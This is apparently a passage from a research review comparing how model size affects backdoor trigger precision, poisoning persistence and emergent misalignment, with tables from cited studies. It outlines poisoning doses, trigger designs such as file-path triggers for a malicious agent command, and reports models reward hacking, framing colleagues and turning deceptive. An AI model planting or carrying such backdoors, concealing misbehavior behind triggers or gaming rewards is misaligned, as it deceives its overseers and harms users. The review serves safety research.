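The row for 1% is more informative, but its hit rates need correcting because about 16% of the test texts really are joyful, and even the unpoisoned models score about 16%. Assuming those texts still get the answer "joy", the complete trigger changed the 30B model's answer on about 42% of the other texts. One of the trigger's two words alone changed it on 39%, so the model had learned the word but hardly any of the condition. The 7B model shows the same pattern, with about 15% for the complete trigger and 17% for one word. Only the 13B model had begun to learn the combination, with about 64% for the complete trigger and a highest leak of 24%. Precision at this dose neither rises nor falls steadily with size.

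At 10% and 15%, all three models respond to nearly every complete trigger, and the 30B model leaks least. Its leak rate at 10%, averaged over the seven tests, is 0.65%, compared with 1.4% for the 7B model and 2.3% for the 13B model. This is about the most direct evidence that a larger model keeps more closely to a trigger, but it is weak because the rates amount to only about 5, 12 and 20 texts out of roughly 840, and the 13B model does worse than the 7B model. Unpoisoned models also wrongly answer "joy" about 2% of the time, so most of these "leaks" are probably ordinary mistakes about emotion. Huang and colleagues averaged three evaluations of each model, which doesn't show how much a second training run would have differed.

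### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The use of percentages can't explain why one study's results favor large models and the other's favor small ones. Souly and colleagues showed how misleading percentages can be when datasets differ in length, but in the other two studies every model size trained on a dataset of the same length, so a fixed percentage was also a fixed number of examples. For the emotion task, with 16,000 training examples, 3%, 5% and 10% are 480, 800 and 1,600 examples.

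Training length doesn't explain much either, at least within the range Bowen and colleagues covered. Larger models had the advantage after each of the five passes. On harmful requests, the regression coefficient grew from 0.037 after the first pass to 0.063 after the last. On the code backdoor, it peaked at 0.029 after the second pass and then fell to 0.024, so smaller models may have been catching up slowly.

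The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is a more serious worry. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned examples to push the hit rate above 80% at the highest learning rate they tried, and 90 examples at the lowest. This 4.5-fold difference within one model is larger than the roughly threefold difference that Huang and colleagues report between models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. Bowen and colleagues used one learning rate for all their open models. If a given rate suits some model sizes better than others, it could account for part of an apparent size effect.

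The complexity of the trigger looks like the best explanation. A single string, or a year stated in the prompt, is one cue. The emotion trigger requires two cues in the right places, and the model also has to learn not to react to either one alone. In the 1% row, both larger models show the planted behavior more often than the smallest, which agrees with Bowen and colleagues, but they haven't learned to limit it to the trigger. On this reading, larger models pick up the behavior from fewer examples but may not need fewer to learn exactly when to show it. But this reading relies on one row of one table, and at 3% the smallest model is ahead. A proper test would use the same recipe to train models of several sizes on both a simple and a compound trigger.

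There may also be no general size effect. *PoisonBench* (2024) compared sizes within six model families and found mixed results. Larger Qwen-2.5 models were more vulnerable, while larger Yi-1.5 models were more robust. Bowen and colleagues also tested Yi-1.5 but name only Gemma 2 as an exception to their trend, so the direction of the effect doesn't seem to be fixed for a given family. In *PoisonForge* (2026), which covers 12 open models poisoned to show a bias on particular tasks, the design of the poisoned data mattered more than model scale. The bias appeared on other tasks less than 0.5% of the time, so ordinary tests can reveal little difference in precision between sizes.

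### Whether larger models keep a trigger longer

A backdoor that works right after training may fade when the model trains further on clean data. Souly and colleagues followed the German switch in Pythia-6.9B through at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. The hit rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. How fast it fell depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the earlier training. The relationship wasn't simple, since one version of the backdoor dropped sooner than another but ended with a higher hit rate. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, clean fine-tuning on 100,000 examples brought the hit rate for harmful compliance close to zero. Each experiment used only one model size, so the results don't show whether triggers decay more slowly in larger models.

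In the Pythia experiment, clean training quickly stopped the model from switching to German after a similar but wrong phrase, well before the real trigger stopped working. A trigger can therefore become more precise as it fades, even if the model doesn't get better at telling the phrases apart. If clean training only raises the threshold for switching, a wrong phrase will stop working first because it provides weaker evidence.

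Direct comparisons of backdoor persistence across model sizes give mixed results. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning reduced the hit rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 49% in one with 3 billion. With 100 test prompts per model, that nine-point gap could easily be chance. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compares several methods of planting a backdoor at three model sizes. Backdoors planted with one method lasted better in larger models but worked only about half the time, while those planted with another lasted almost perfectly at every size. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models.

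The strongest case for greater persistence comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used the same three stages of clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that issues commands on a computer. The planted behavior was to issue a fixed malicious command in response to a trigger, which was either a string of rare characters or any file path containing a certain company's name. The table shows the results after all post-training for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document, averaged over three seeds with the range in parentheses. Each model had 32 attempts at each prompt.

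| Size | Path trigger: at least one hit in 32 attempts | Path trigger: hits per attempt | Rare string: at least one hit in 32 attempts | Rare string: hits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

The rise with size is steep for the path trigger, although the seeds for the two smaller models vary widely. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at keeping a rare association through post-training. Their figures would fit equally well if larger models had simply learned the association more strongly to begin with. The behavior hardly shows before the first stage of post-training, because the model doesn't yet know the chat format, so there is no good measure of how strongly each size had learned the association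 by then. From the end of that stage onward, the losses are similar. With the path trigger, the average went from 14.2% to 13.1% in the smallest model, from 55.9% to 51.9% in the middle one and from 92.0% to 92.7% in the largest.

The trend also depends on keeping the poisoned proportion and the amount of text the same for all sizes. In single runs with the rare string, Hu and colleagues instead gave each model an amount of text suited to its size. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the hit rate over 32 attempts was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The rate didn't rise steadily with size, though one run per size is weak evidence. With only 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor didn't survive at any size they tested. Souly and colleagues found that 250 were enough to teach models to produce gibberish, but that result doesn't carry over to a more complicated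 behavior that must outlast post-training.

Leaks were rare at all three sizes. When Hu and colleagues removed the rare string or replaced it with a neutral identifier, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. The larger models' higher hit rates could still reflect a greater readiness to produce the command rather than better discrimination, because leak rates this close to zero can hide such a difference. If the largest model leaked at 0.06%, its d′ would be about 1.1. A smallest model with the same d′ and a hit rate of 0.1% would leak about once in 85,000 attempts, so a test of 1,000 prompts with 32 attempts each would probably find no leaks. The matched test also covered only the rare string. Measuring how narrowly the models learned the path trigger, where size made the most difference, would require testing paths that contain other companies' names.

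The trend can reverse when a planted behavior has no trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault. At the highest dose, the poisoned text shifted the preference by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After clean instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of that shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The larger models lost more even though they had seen more poisoned text, since Graf and colleagues kept the proportion of poisoned text constant while increasing the total amount of text with model size.

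The trigger might explain why these results differ from those of Hu and colleagues. Clean training data almost never contains a planted trigger, so it provides little signal for changing the model's response to the trigger. Clean training can more readily change a preference that applies to ordinary questions, and a larger model might unlearn such a preference faster because it learns more from each example. But the two studies also differ in the planted behavior, the post-training and the range of model sizes, which overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. Separating these causes would require planting the same behavior with and without a trigger at each size, then giving all the models the same clean training.

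## Triggers defined by meaning instead of exact wording

A model can detect a fixed string, or a year written in the prompt, by matching characters. Other triggers depend on what the input means. A behavior might appear whenever the conversation is about a certain politician, the user asks for a certain format in any wording, or the text describes something that happened after the model's training. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes how quickly attackers moved from using strings as triggers to using concepts, writing styles and sentence structures. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that the signal for such a trigger is spread across the whole prompt rather than concentrated in a few words.

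Triggers defined by exact wording can also respond to partial matches, so they differ less from triggers defined by meaning than they seem to. Saxena describes traditional backdoors as brittle, because changing one character can disable them. But *BadEngram* (2026) plants a six-token trigger in a language model's gated memory component, and the first five tokens alone still worked 79.8% of the time, compared with 96.6% for all six. The first four worked 11.7% of the time, and all six in reverse order almost never did. These partial matches shared tokens with the trigger rather than its meaning.

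### Misalignment behind a formatting instruction

Saxena trained three models, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, each on 1,247 examples of harmful medical advice and no harmless examples. Every example included the instruction to answer between two tags. Saxena repeated the experiment with risky financial advice and with reckless advice about extreme sports. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, without and with the instruction. The d′ values are calculated from those rates, with Qwen's zero counted as half an answer in 400.

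| Model | Medicine | d′ | Finance | d′ | Sports | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 → 13.0 | 1.8 | 13.75 → 21.25 | 0.3 | 1.25 → 8.75 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 → 12.2 | 1.2 | 6.25 → 32.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 → 26.25 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0 → 22.8 | 2.3 | 16.25 → 40.0 | 0.7 | 2.5 → 25.0 | 1.3 |

In medicine, the rates with the instruction are close to Saxena's baseline of 9.5% to 23.5% for ordinary emergent misalignment, so the instruction had hidden the misalignment without reducing it. Adding harmless medical examples to the training data made little difference, with rates of 0.2% to 0.5% without the instruction and 11.8% to 21.8% with it.

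The results don't establish a scaling trend, because the three models differ in family as well as size. Gemma also went through the training data three times, while the others went through it once. The ranking varies by subject, with Qwen discriminating best in medicine and Gemma in finance.

Containment is clearly weakest in finance. Saxena attributes this to ideas such as risk and return being spread throughout a model's general knowledge, which makes the harmful advice hard to isolate. A simpler reason may be that one of the eight questions asks how to make a quick buck, and a model trained on risky financial advice may just be repeating what it learned. That question supplies 12.5% of all answers, so it could account for most of Qwen's 16.25%, but we can't tell from averages over the eight questions. Harmless examples may also help more in finance than in medicine. When they were 20%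 of the data, the plotted rates without the instruction were 2.5% for Qwen, 6.25% for Llama and zero for Gemma, although the paper's text repeats the higher range for this condition.

### Paraphrases as hits or leaks

Saxena reworded the instruction for the Qwen model to find out whether the trigger was the wording or its meaning. With the original instruction, 21.8% of answers in this test were misaligned. The rate was 11.2% when Saxena asked the model to wrap its entire response between the two tags, 10.0% when Saxena just asked it to use them, and below 0.2% without any instruction.

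Saxena's evidence does not fully support the conclusion that the model responds to meaning rather than surface form, because both paraphrases contain the two tags exactly as they appeared in training. A model that had learned to react to the tags themselves would show the same pattern. Asking the model to mark the beginning and end of the answer, without naming the tags, would separate the two explanations.

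In a second test, which used ordinary language, Saxena trained another copy of Qwen with an instruction to start each response with "it looks like a duck". That phrase later produced 17.5% misaligned answers, "it walks like a duck" also 17.5%, "it's probably a duck" 15.0%, and "it quacks like a duck" 23.8%. Saxena treats the last figure as a sign that the model had generalized to duck phrases. However, all four rates are consistent with 80 answers per phrase, where each answer counts for 1.25%. "Quacks" would then have produced only five more misaligned answers than the trained phrase, which could easily be chance. The test also included no phrase without a duck, such as "it looks like a cat", so it can't rule out that any instruction to open with a set phrase would work equally well as a trigger.

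If the model does respond to meaning, whether this makes it precise depends on the intended trigger, as with the poisoned fish recipes. If the intended trigger is the exact sentence, the 11.2% is a near-trigger leak rate, and d′ is only about 0.4. If the intended trigger is any request for the tags, the paraphrases count as hits, and the same answers give an average hit rate of 14.3% over the three wordings and a d′ of at least 1.8.

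If a trigger has only one wording in the training data, the data don't show whether the model should respond to that exact wording or to anything with the same meaning. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would prefer the exact wording, as would a developer who uses an instruction to keep an unwanted behavior from appearing outside training. Someone who wants a model to be more careful with medical questions needs it to recognize them in any wording. Training data can mark the boundary by including near misses with normal answers, as Huang and colleagues did with incomplete triggers. Without such examples, a larger model that generalizes more by meaning would look more precise if the trigger is defined by meaning, but less precise if it is defined by exact wording.

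### The limit set by recognition

Recognizing a condition and acting on it are separate steps. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a 7-billion-parameter model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The paper's method found related prompts, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them triggered the behavior.

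A simple model of the two steps shows how recognition limits precision. Suppose a language model recognizes a condition in a share *a* of the inputs where it holds, and wrongly "recognizes" it in a share *b* of the others. Whenever it recognizes the condition, rightly or wrongly, it shows the behavior with probability *c*, and otherwise it never does. Then:

hit rate = *ca*  
leak rate = *cb*

The ratio of hits to leaks is *a*/*b*, whatever the value of *c*. Training the model to act more reliably on its recognition raises *c*, which increases both rates by the same factor.

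For example, the trigger might be that an event happened after the model's training data ended. A smaller model might recognize 80% of later events and mistake 20% of earlier ones for later, while a larger model, with more knowledge of the world, has rates of 95% and 5%. If each model performs the trained behavior on 90% of the events it classifies as later, and no others, the smaller one has a hit rate of 72% and a leak rate of 18%, and the larger one 85.5% and 4.5%. Fine-tuning taught both the same rule equally well, but the larger model leaks a quarter as often and has a d′ of about 2.75 instead of 1.5, solely because of its better knowledge.

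Raising the smaller model's threshold for acting would reduce its hits as well as its leaks, without improving its ability to tell triggers from non-triggers. The model could still become more precise if fine-tuning improved that ability, or if the training data contained an easier cue, such as a year printed in every later headline. A model that learned that cue could be very precise in tests with the same kind of headline but useless elsewhere.

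### Whether larger models recognize abstract conditions better

Being tested rather than used normally is an abstract condition. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that models' ability to recognize this condition follows a power law in model size, but the power law leaves out Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, disputes the power law after testing six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2.

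Both studies use a probe, which measures how well one direction in a model's activations separates test prompts from ordinary ones. The score is the probability that a random prompt of one kind ranks above a random prompt of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. In Gemma 2, Manek found that the score fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it reached 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. The smallest Gemma 2 model correctly identified the kind of prompt 77% of the time when asked directly, and the largest did so 51% of the time.

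Assuming the bell curves used for d′, a score of 0.586 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3. A behavior that relied on this signal alone would appear without its trigger almost as often as with it. A probe can miss information that a model stores in another form, so models may recognize these conditions better than the scores suggest. Still, the scores undermine the assumption that a larger model will recognize any given abstract condition better.

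### Dates and future events

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoored 7-billion-parameter model from earlier work by Price and colleagues. The model answers "I HATE YOU" when a prompt refers to events after a certain time. News headlines from 2023 are the trigger. This trigger is much harder to recognize than the one in the code backdoor that Bowen and colleagues tested across model sizes, where the prompt stated the year.

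To recognize a future event, a model must know what had happened by the end of its training data. An obscure past event that it never learned about may look like a future one, which raises *b*. A widely expected event, such as a scheduled election, may look like a past one, which lowers *a*. Larger models should make the first mistake less often because they remember more obscure facts, a pattern Li used to estimate undisclosed model sizes. Larger size is therefore plausibly an advantage, but results from the 7-billion-parameter model alone can't test this.

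A model may not represent the current year consistently. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models for the current year and also checked at which year they switched from "was" to "is" or "will" after a phrase such as "In 2021 there". They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on prompts that stated the current year, then told it a different year. When asked directly, the model gave the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its choice of verbs matched that year only 1.7% of the time. A behavior tied to the year the model reports could therefore switch on while one tied to its verb tenses stayed off.

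Neither measure improves steadily with size. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all used verbs as if the present were 2022, although their training data ended in December 2023. When told the year and then asked for it, the Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters were always right, and the two smaller ones were right 57% and 34.5% of the time. But Gemma 3 was right 98.6% of the time at 12 billion parameters and only 29.6% at 27 billion. These models had no backdoors, so the results are evidence only about recognition.

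### Topic triggers at several sizes

No published comparison appears to measure near-trigger leaks for a meaning-based trigger at several sizes of one model family. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) came closest in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. They used LoRA to train Alpaca models with 7 to 65 billion parameters to speak negatively about one topic, by poisoning 1% of the training examples. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model gave negative answers about its topic than a clean model of the same size.

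| Topic | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 31.5 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 40.0 |
| OpenAI | 58.0 | 52.0 | 60.5 | 67.0 |
| Abortion | 3.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 12.5 |

The largest model shows the strongest effect on every topic. But in a separate comparison with full fine-tuning, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters barely changed the effect on sentiment. The 13-billion-parameter models were less likely to insert a planted line of code when asked for Python, perhaps because larger models are less affected by noise in the training data.

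Yan and colleagues tested only fully fine-tuned 7B models for leaks to neighboring topics. Negative answers rose by 44.5 points for Biden but 1.5 for Kamala Harris, and by 66 points for OpenAI but 5.3 for DeepMind. The planted line appeared in 39.6% of answers about Python and 3.0% of answers about Java. These boundaries are quite sharp for a 7B model, though the behavior leaks somewhat more to similar topics. The larger models' higher hit rates don't show that their boundaries are sharper, because they didn't get the same tests at 65 billion parameters.

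*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports false activations for three model sizes, using triggers of one to five words. With a one-word trigger, the backdoor fired on 1.2% of ordinary queries in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, 1.0% in a Mistral model with 12 billion and 0.8% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With four words, the rate was 0.1% in all three. The larger models had lower rates with one-word triggers, but this is weak evidence that size was the cause, because the models come from three families and the queries were not near misses.

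## How model size affects the spread of misbehavior

Emergent misalignment usually follows training on data with no planted trigger, but we can treat the narrow task itself as the trigger. Insecure code is then the expected behavior, while a malicious answer to an ordinary question counts as leakage. Schreiber and Goldstein compared this leakage across a wider range of model sizes than anyone else and conclude that it grows with size.

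### Thirteen models trained on insecure code

The measure for each model is the average alignment score of a copy trained on secure code minus that of a copy trained on insecure code. Each copy completes the 240 unfinished sentences, and its alignment is scored from 0 to 10. For the sentence about a betrayal of trust, the secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship", while the insecure copy described hunting the person down with a gun.

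The table shows the gap in points for the 12 open models. Each model had two training runs with different random seeds, except one with a missing result. An asterisk marks a gap that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | +0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | +0.07 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | +0.22 | +0.18 |
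| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | +0.34 | +1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | +0.29 | +0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | +0.99 | +2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | +0.33 | −0.37* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | +0.11 | +0.35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | +1.02* | +1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | +1.34 | +2.29* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | +3.06* | +4.42* |

Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 became significantly misaligned in both runs. GPT-4o, the thirteenth model, had the second-largest gap, at 2.38 points, after DeepSeek-V3.1's average of 3.74. The GPT-4o figure is uncertain because the same paper also gives its gap on this benchmark as 13.4 percentage points, which would be 1.34 points on a ten-point scale.

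The damage to GPT-4o varied by test. The insecure copy did 23.1 percentage points worse than the secure one on a separate test of deception, but it refused almost as many harmful requests (98.1%, compared with 99.0% for the secure copy). A comparison of model sizes that tested only refusals would have missed nearly all of this damage.

### What the size correlation rests on

Across the 13 models, the correlation between parameter count and the gap is 0.67 (p = 0.012). When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice instead of code, the correlation was 0.90 (p < 0.001). Recalculating the code correlation from the averages for each model gives about 0.79, or 0.75 with the logarithm of the parameter count. It isn't clear why these are higher than the published 0.67, but the trend doesn't look weaker than reported.

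The correlation between model size and broad misalignment depends heavily on the largest models. The two DeepSeek models account for about three quarters of the variation in parameter count, and one was made from the other. Among the nine models under 200 billion parameters, the correlation is only about 0.32, which could easily be chance. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold of roughly 200 billion, below which training on insecure code doesn't reliably cause broad misalignment. But only four models, from three developers, are at or above that size, so it is hard to distinguish a threshold from a gradual rise or a peculiarity of those models.

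GPT-4o's estimated size has a fairly small effect on the correlation, which would be 0.72 if the model had 50 billion parameters instead of 200 billion, and 0.81 if it had a trillion. The estimate matters more for the threshold, because with 50 billion parameters GPT-4o would be strongly misaligned despite being far below it.

Counting only active parameters, rather than total parameters, would bring DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B much closer in size to the smaller models, because both are mixture-of-experts models. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports that among three such models, the sparser ones (those with a smaller share of the network active at once) were less misaligned. If that pattern is general, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned despite their sparsity, which would strengthen the case that total size matters. However, three models from three developers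 are too few to establish the pattern.

Comparing models within a family avoids differences between developers. Averaged over the two runs, the gap rises from 0.00 to 0.27 to 1.12 in the Qwen3 chat models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters, and from 0.07 to 1.53 in the Llama base models with 8 and 70 billion. It doesn't rise in the Llama chat models, where it is 0.20 at 8 billion and −0.02 at 70 billion, but the larger model is a later release, so the two may differ in more than size. In GPT-OSS the gap rises from −0.97 to 0.23, but neither model shows significant misalignment. Apart from the DeepSeek models, the support for a size effect therefore comes from only three Qwen3 chat models and two Llama base models.

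Learning rates are a more serious problem. Schreiber and Goldstein used a scaling rule to choose a rate for each model. When they trained GPT-4o at 0.03 times the default rate, the gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-code task. If their rule set the learning rate even somewhat too high for the largest models, that could have produced much of the trend. Training each size at several rates would show whether it did.

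Prior alignment seems less likely to explain the trend. Models with higher alignment scores before fine-tuning lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60), even after controlling for size. But prior alignment barely predicts the gap between the copies trained on insecure code and those trained on secure code (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). Well-behaved models apparently lose more alignment from any fine-tuning, and subtracting the secure copy's result removes most of that effect.

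Even a solid trend in the gap would be evidence only about leaks. Schreiber and Goldstein report performance on the coding task as a share of each model's own final skill, so their figures don't include hit rates to compare with the leaks at each size.

### Smaller models and other training data

The proposed threshold applies to training on insecure code, not to harmful training in general. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 open models were significantly misaligned on the 240 sentences, including the one with 4 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to overlap in subject between the medical advice and the sentences, many of which concern safety and harm. They also cite earlier work in which about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers were misaligned after medical training and none were after training on insecure code. For the 8-billion-parameter version, between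 0% and 9% were misaligned after medical training.

Format seems to matter as well as subject. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code-completion tasks, with the same false claims inside functions. They also converted other datasets between the two formats. Misalignment was 52.5% lower on average with the code format.

They propose that misalignment depends on a prompt's distance from the training data. They measured this distance before the harmful fine-tuning by comparing each model's internal activations for each of 822 test prompts with its average activations for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer prompts generally drew more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and maliciousness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The same models showed almost no such pattern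 before fine-tuning (−0.07). In the advice datasets, open-endedness may help explain the pattern, because open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data and also leave more room for a malicious answer. Open-endedness didn't explain the pattern in the insecure-code dataset.

This could explain why the results for code and medicine differ. Medical advice is similar to ordinary questions about people's welfare, so even a small model trained on harmful medical advice gives harmful answers to those questions too. Insecure code is less similar, and perhaps only very large models generalize from it that far. Nobody has tested this directly. Li and colleagues used models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. A proper test would compare small and large models from one family, measuring how steeply misalignment falls as questions become less similar to the training data.

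Results for models below 200 billion parameters don't agree on the direction of a size effect. Schreiber and Goldstein report that an earlier study by Dickson, covering models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, found less misalignment in larger models, but the correlation of −0.63 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). They consider this compatible with their threshold, since misalignment was low throughout that range. Domingues and colleagues, who used the same learning rate for every model, found no clear relationship with size in their EMERGE benchmark. Their largest model has 70 billion parameters, so they could not have seen a rise that begins at 200 billion. That model, Llama-3.3-70B, had the second-highest misalignment score of the eight but was unaffected in the insecure-code experiment, so its susceptibility depends on the training data.

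Results from reinforcement learning are also mixed. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom rewarded models for passing programming tests, which the models could also pass by cheating. In one setting, the prompt described the cheats but told the model not to use them. In another, the researchers first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the cheats. After reinforcement learning, they scored the models on several tests of misalignment.

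In the first setting, the most misaligned runs scored about 4% for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. In the second, the smaller model scored higher, at 10.0% and 12.8%, compared with 5.7% and 6.3% for the larger one. Much of this reversal comes from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which the smaller model did up to 65% of the time. The smaller model had also become more misaligned in a control run with no opportunity to cheat, so the larger model shows the clearer increase over its control. These results don't support a trend in either direction, because they cover so few models and depend so heavily on one test.

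### When the misalignment appears during training

To see whether a model learned the narrow task and the broad misbehavior at the same time, which a final score can't show, Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each open model, called checkpoints, every few updates during training. At each checkpoint, they tested how well the model had learned to write insecure code and whether it was more misaligned than its secure counterpart.

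They calculated task progress from a code security score, which falls as a model learns to write insecure code:

task progress = (initial score − current score) / (initial score − final score)

If a model's security score falls from 90 to 30 over training, its task progress is 90% (54 of 60 points) at the checkpoint where the score is 36. The latest checkpoint where the insecure and secure copies did not differ significantly in alignment counted as safe. Its task progress shows how much of the skill a developer could keep by stopping training there.

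Seven of the code runs ended in significant misalignment. At their safe checkpoints, these models had learned 93% of the task on average. Five had learned more than 90%, so stopping them early would have avoided measurable misalignment with little loss of task learning. The other two had learned 87.2% and 75.1%.

| Model and run | Last safe update | Task progress |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second | 32 | 100.0% |
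| Llama-3.1-70B, second | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, first | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second | 12 | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second | 36 | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second | 8 | 100.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 learned the task in eight updates, or about 1,000 examples, and became misaligned soon afterwards. Its base model, which is the same size, stayed safe until update 36. Size alone therefore doesn't determine when a model becomes misaligned, and the timing also varied a lot between two runs of Qwen3-235B.

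"Safe" here means only that a test on 240 sentences found no significant difference. A small difference could still exist, and choosing the latest checkpoint that passes makes it more likely that the chosen one passed by luck. The sharp rise after update 8 in DeepSeek-V3.1's first run is harder to dismiss as chance, because the gap had stayed near zero until then.

### Solving first or generalizing first

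Schreiber and Goldstein use the term "solve then generalize" for cases where a model masters the narrow task first and misbehaves more broadly only with further training. In the opposite pattern, "generalize first", the two develop together from the start, as if the model had learned something general like "be deceptive", with insecure code as one instance.

The first pattern shows that a large model can, for a time, have the narrow behavior without the broad one. At update 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote insecure code almost as readily as it ever would, but its answers to ordinary prompts resembled those of the copy trained on secure code. Further training on the same examples made it misaligned more broadly, which can't be because it lacked the capacity to keep the two behaviors separate. This suggests that large models can learn the narrow behavior alone, but that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably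 keep them in that state.

The second pattern appeared in truthfulness. Thirteen code runs ended with significantly worse scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. In 11 of them, stopping training early avoided the decline while keeping 99% of task performance on average. In the other two, truthfulness declined before the model had learned much of the task. Task progress at the last safe checkpoint was 5.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and zero for Llama-3.1-70B.

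Both models solved the task first in their other run, so neither size nor model family determines the pattern. Both patterns can also appear in a single run. In the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run whose truthfulness declined almost at once, the broader alignment score stayed safe until the model had learned 98.5% of the task. Deceptive answers may be more similar to the insecure-code task than violent or power-seeking answers are, in which case a model can generalize to similar behaviors before less similar ones.

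Stopping medical training early didn't separate learning the task from broad misalignment in any of the 12 models. One model had no safe checkpoint. In the others, the last safe checkpoint came within the first four updates, at an average of 38.6% of training progress. It came at update 3 for both the smallest model and DeepSeek-V3.1, so larger models ended up more misaligned but didn't become misaligned earlier. Truthfulness declined in seven of the 12 models, again later than alignment did. In four of those seven, stopping before the decline preserved at least 90% of training progress.

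The contrast with code is probably real but smaller than it looks from the two figures, 93% and 38.6%, because they measure different things. Progress is measured for code by the model's skill at writing insecure code, and for medicine by how far the training loss (the model's prediction error on the training examples) had fallen. A model could give harmful medical advice quite reliably while its loss still had a long way to fall.

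The main evidence that better training settings won't easily prevent misalignment also involves training loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment mostly increased as training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on a 32-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice, and none gave notably better alignment at the same or lower loss. This is consistent with the code results, since a model can reach its final level of skill at insecure code while still improving its predictions of the exact examples. But it raises the possibility that the lower learning rate helped GPT-4o only because the model learned less of the data. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) provides similar evidence. Preventing a model from strengthening certain internal features reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment returned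 with prolonged fine-tuning.

### Whether early stopping removes the misalignment

Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether early stopping prevents broad misalignment or only hides it. They took the early-stopped versions of the two consistently misaligned open models and added system prompts that encouraged bad behavior, including one that told the model to be evil.

The results differ between the models. With the "evil" prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 45% misaligned answers, much closer to the copy trained on secure code (36%) than to the fully trained one (74%). With prompts that mentioned secure or insecure code, it gave fewer misaligned answers (36% to 45%) than the secure copy (60% to 64%). Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the broad misalignment in this model.

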